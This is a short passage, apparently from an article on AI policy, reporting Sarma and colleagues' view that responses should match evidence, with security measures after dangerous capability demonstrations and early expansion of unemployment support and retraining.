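For that reason, Sarma and colleagues advise against triggering policies automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were supposed to last for years, and no single achievement changed policy dramatically. They would instead match the response to the evidence. Security measures should follow demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, even before a company releases the model, while help for workers can follow job losses. But expanding unemployment insurance and retraining programs takes years, so governments would have to start expanding them before the job losses.
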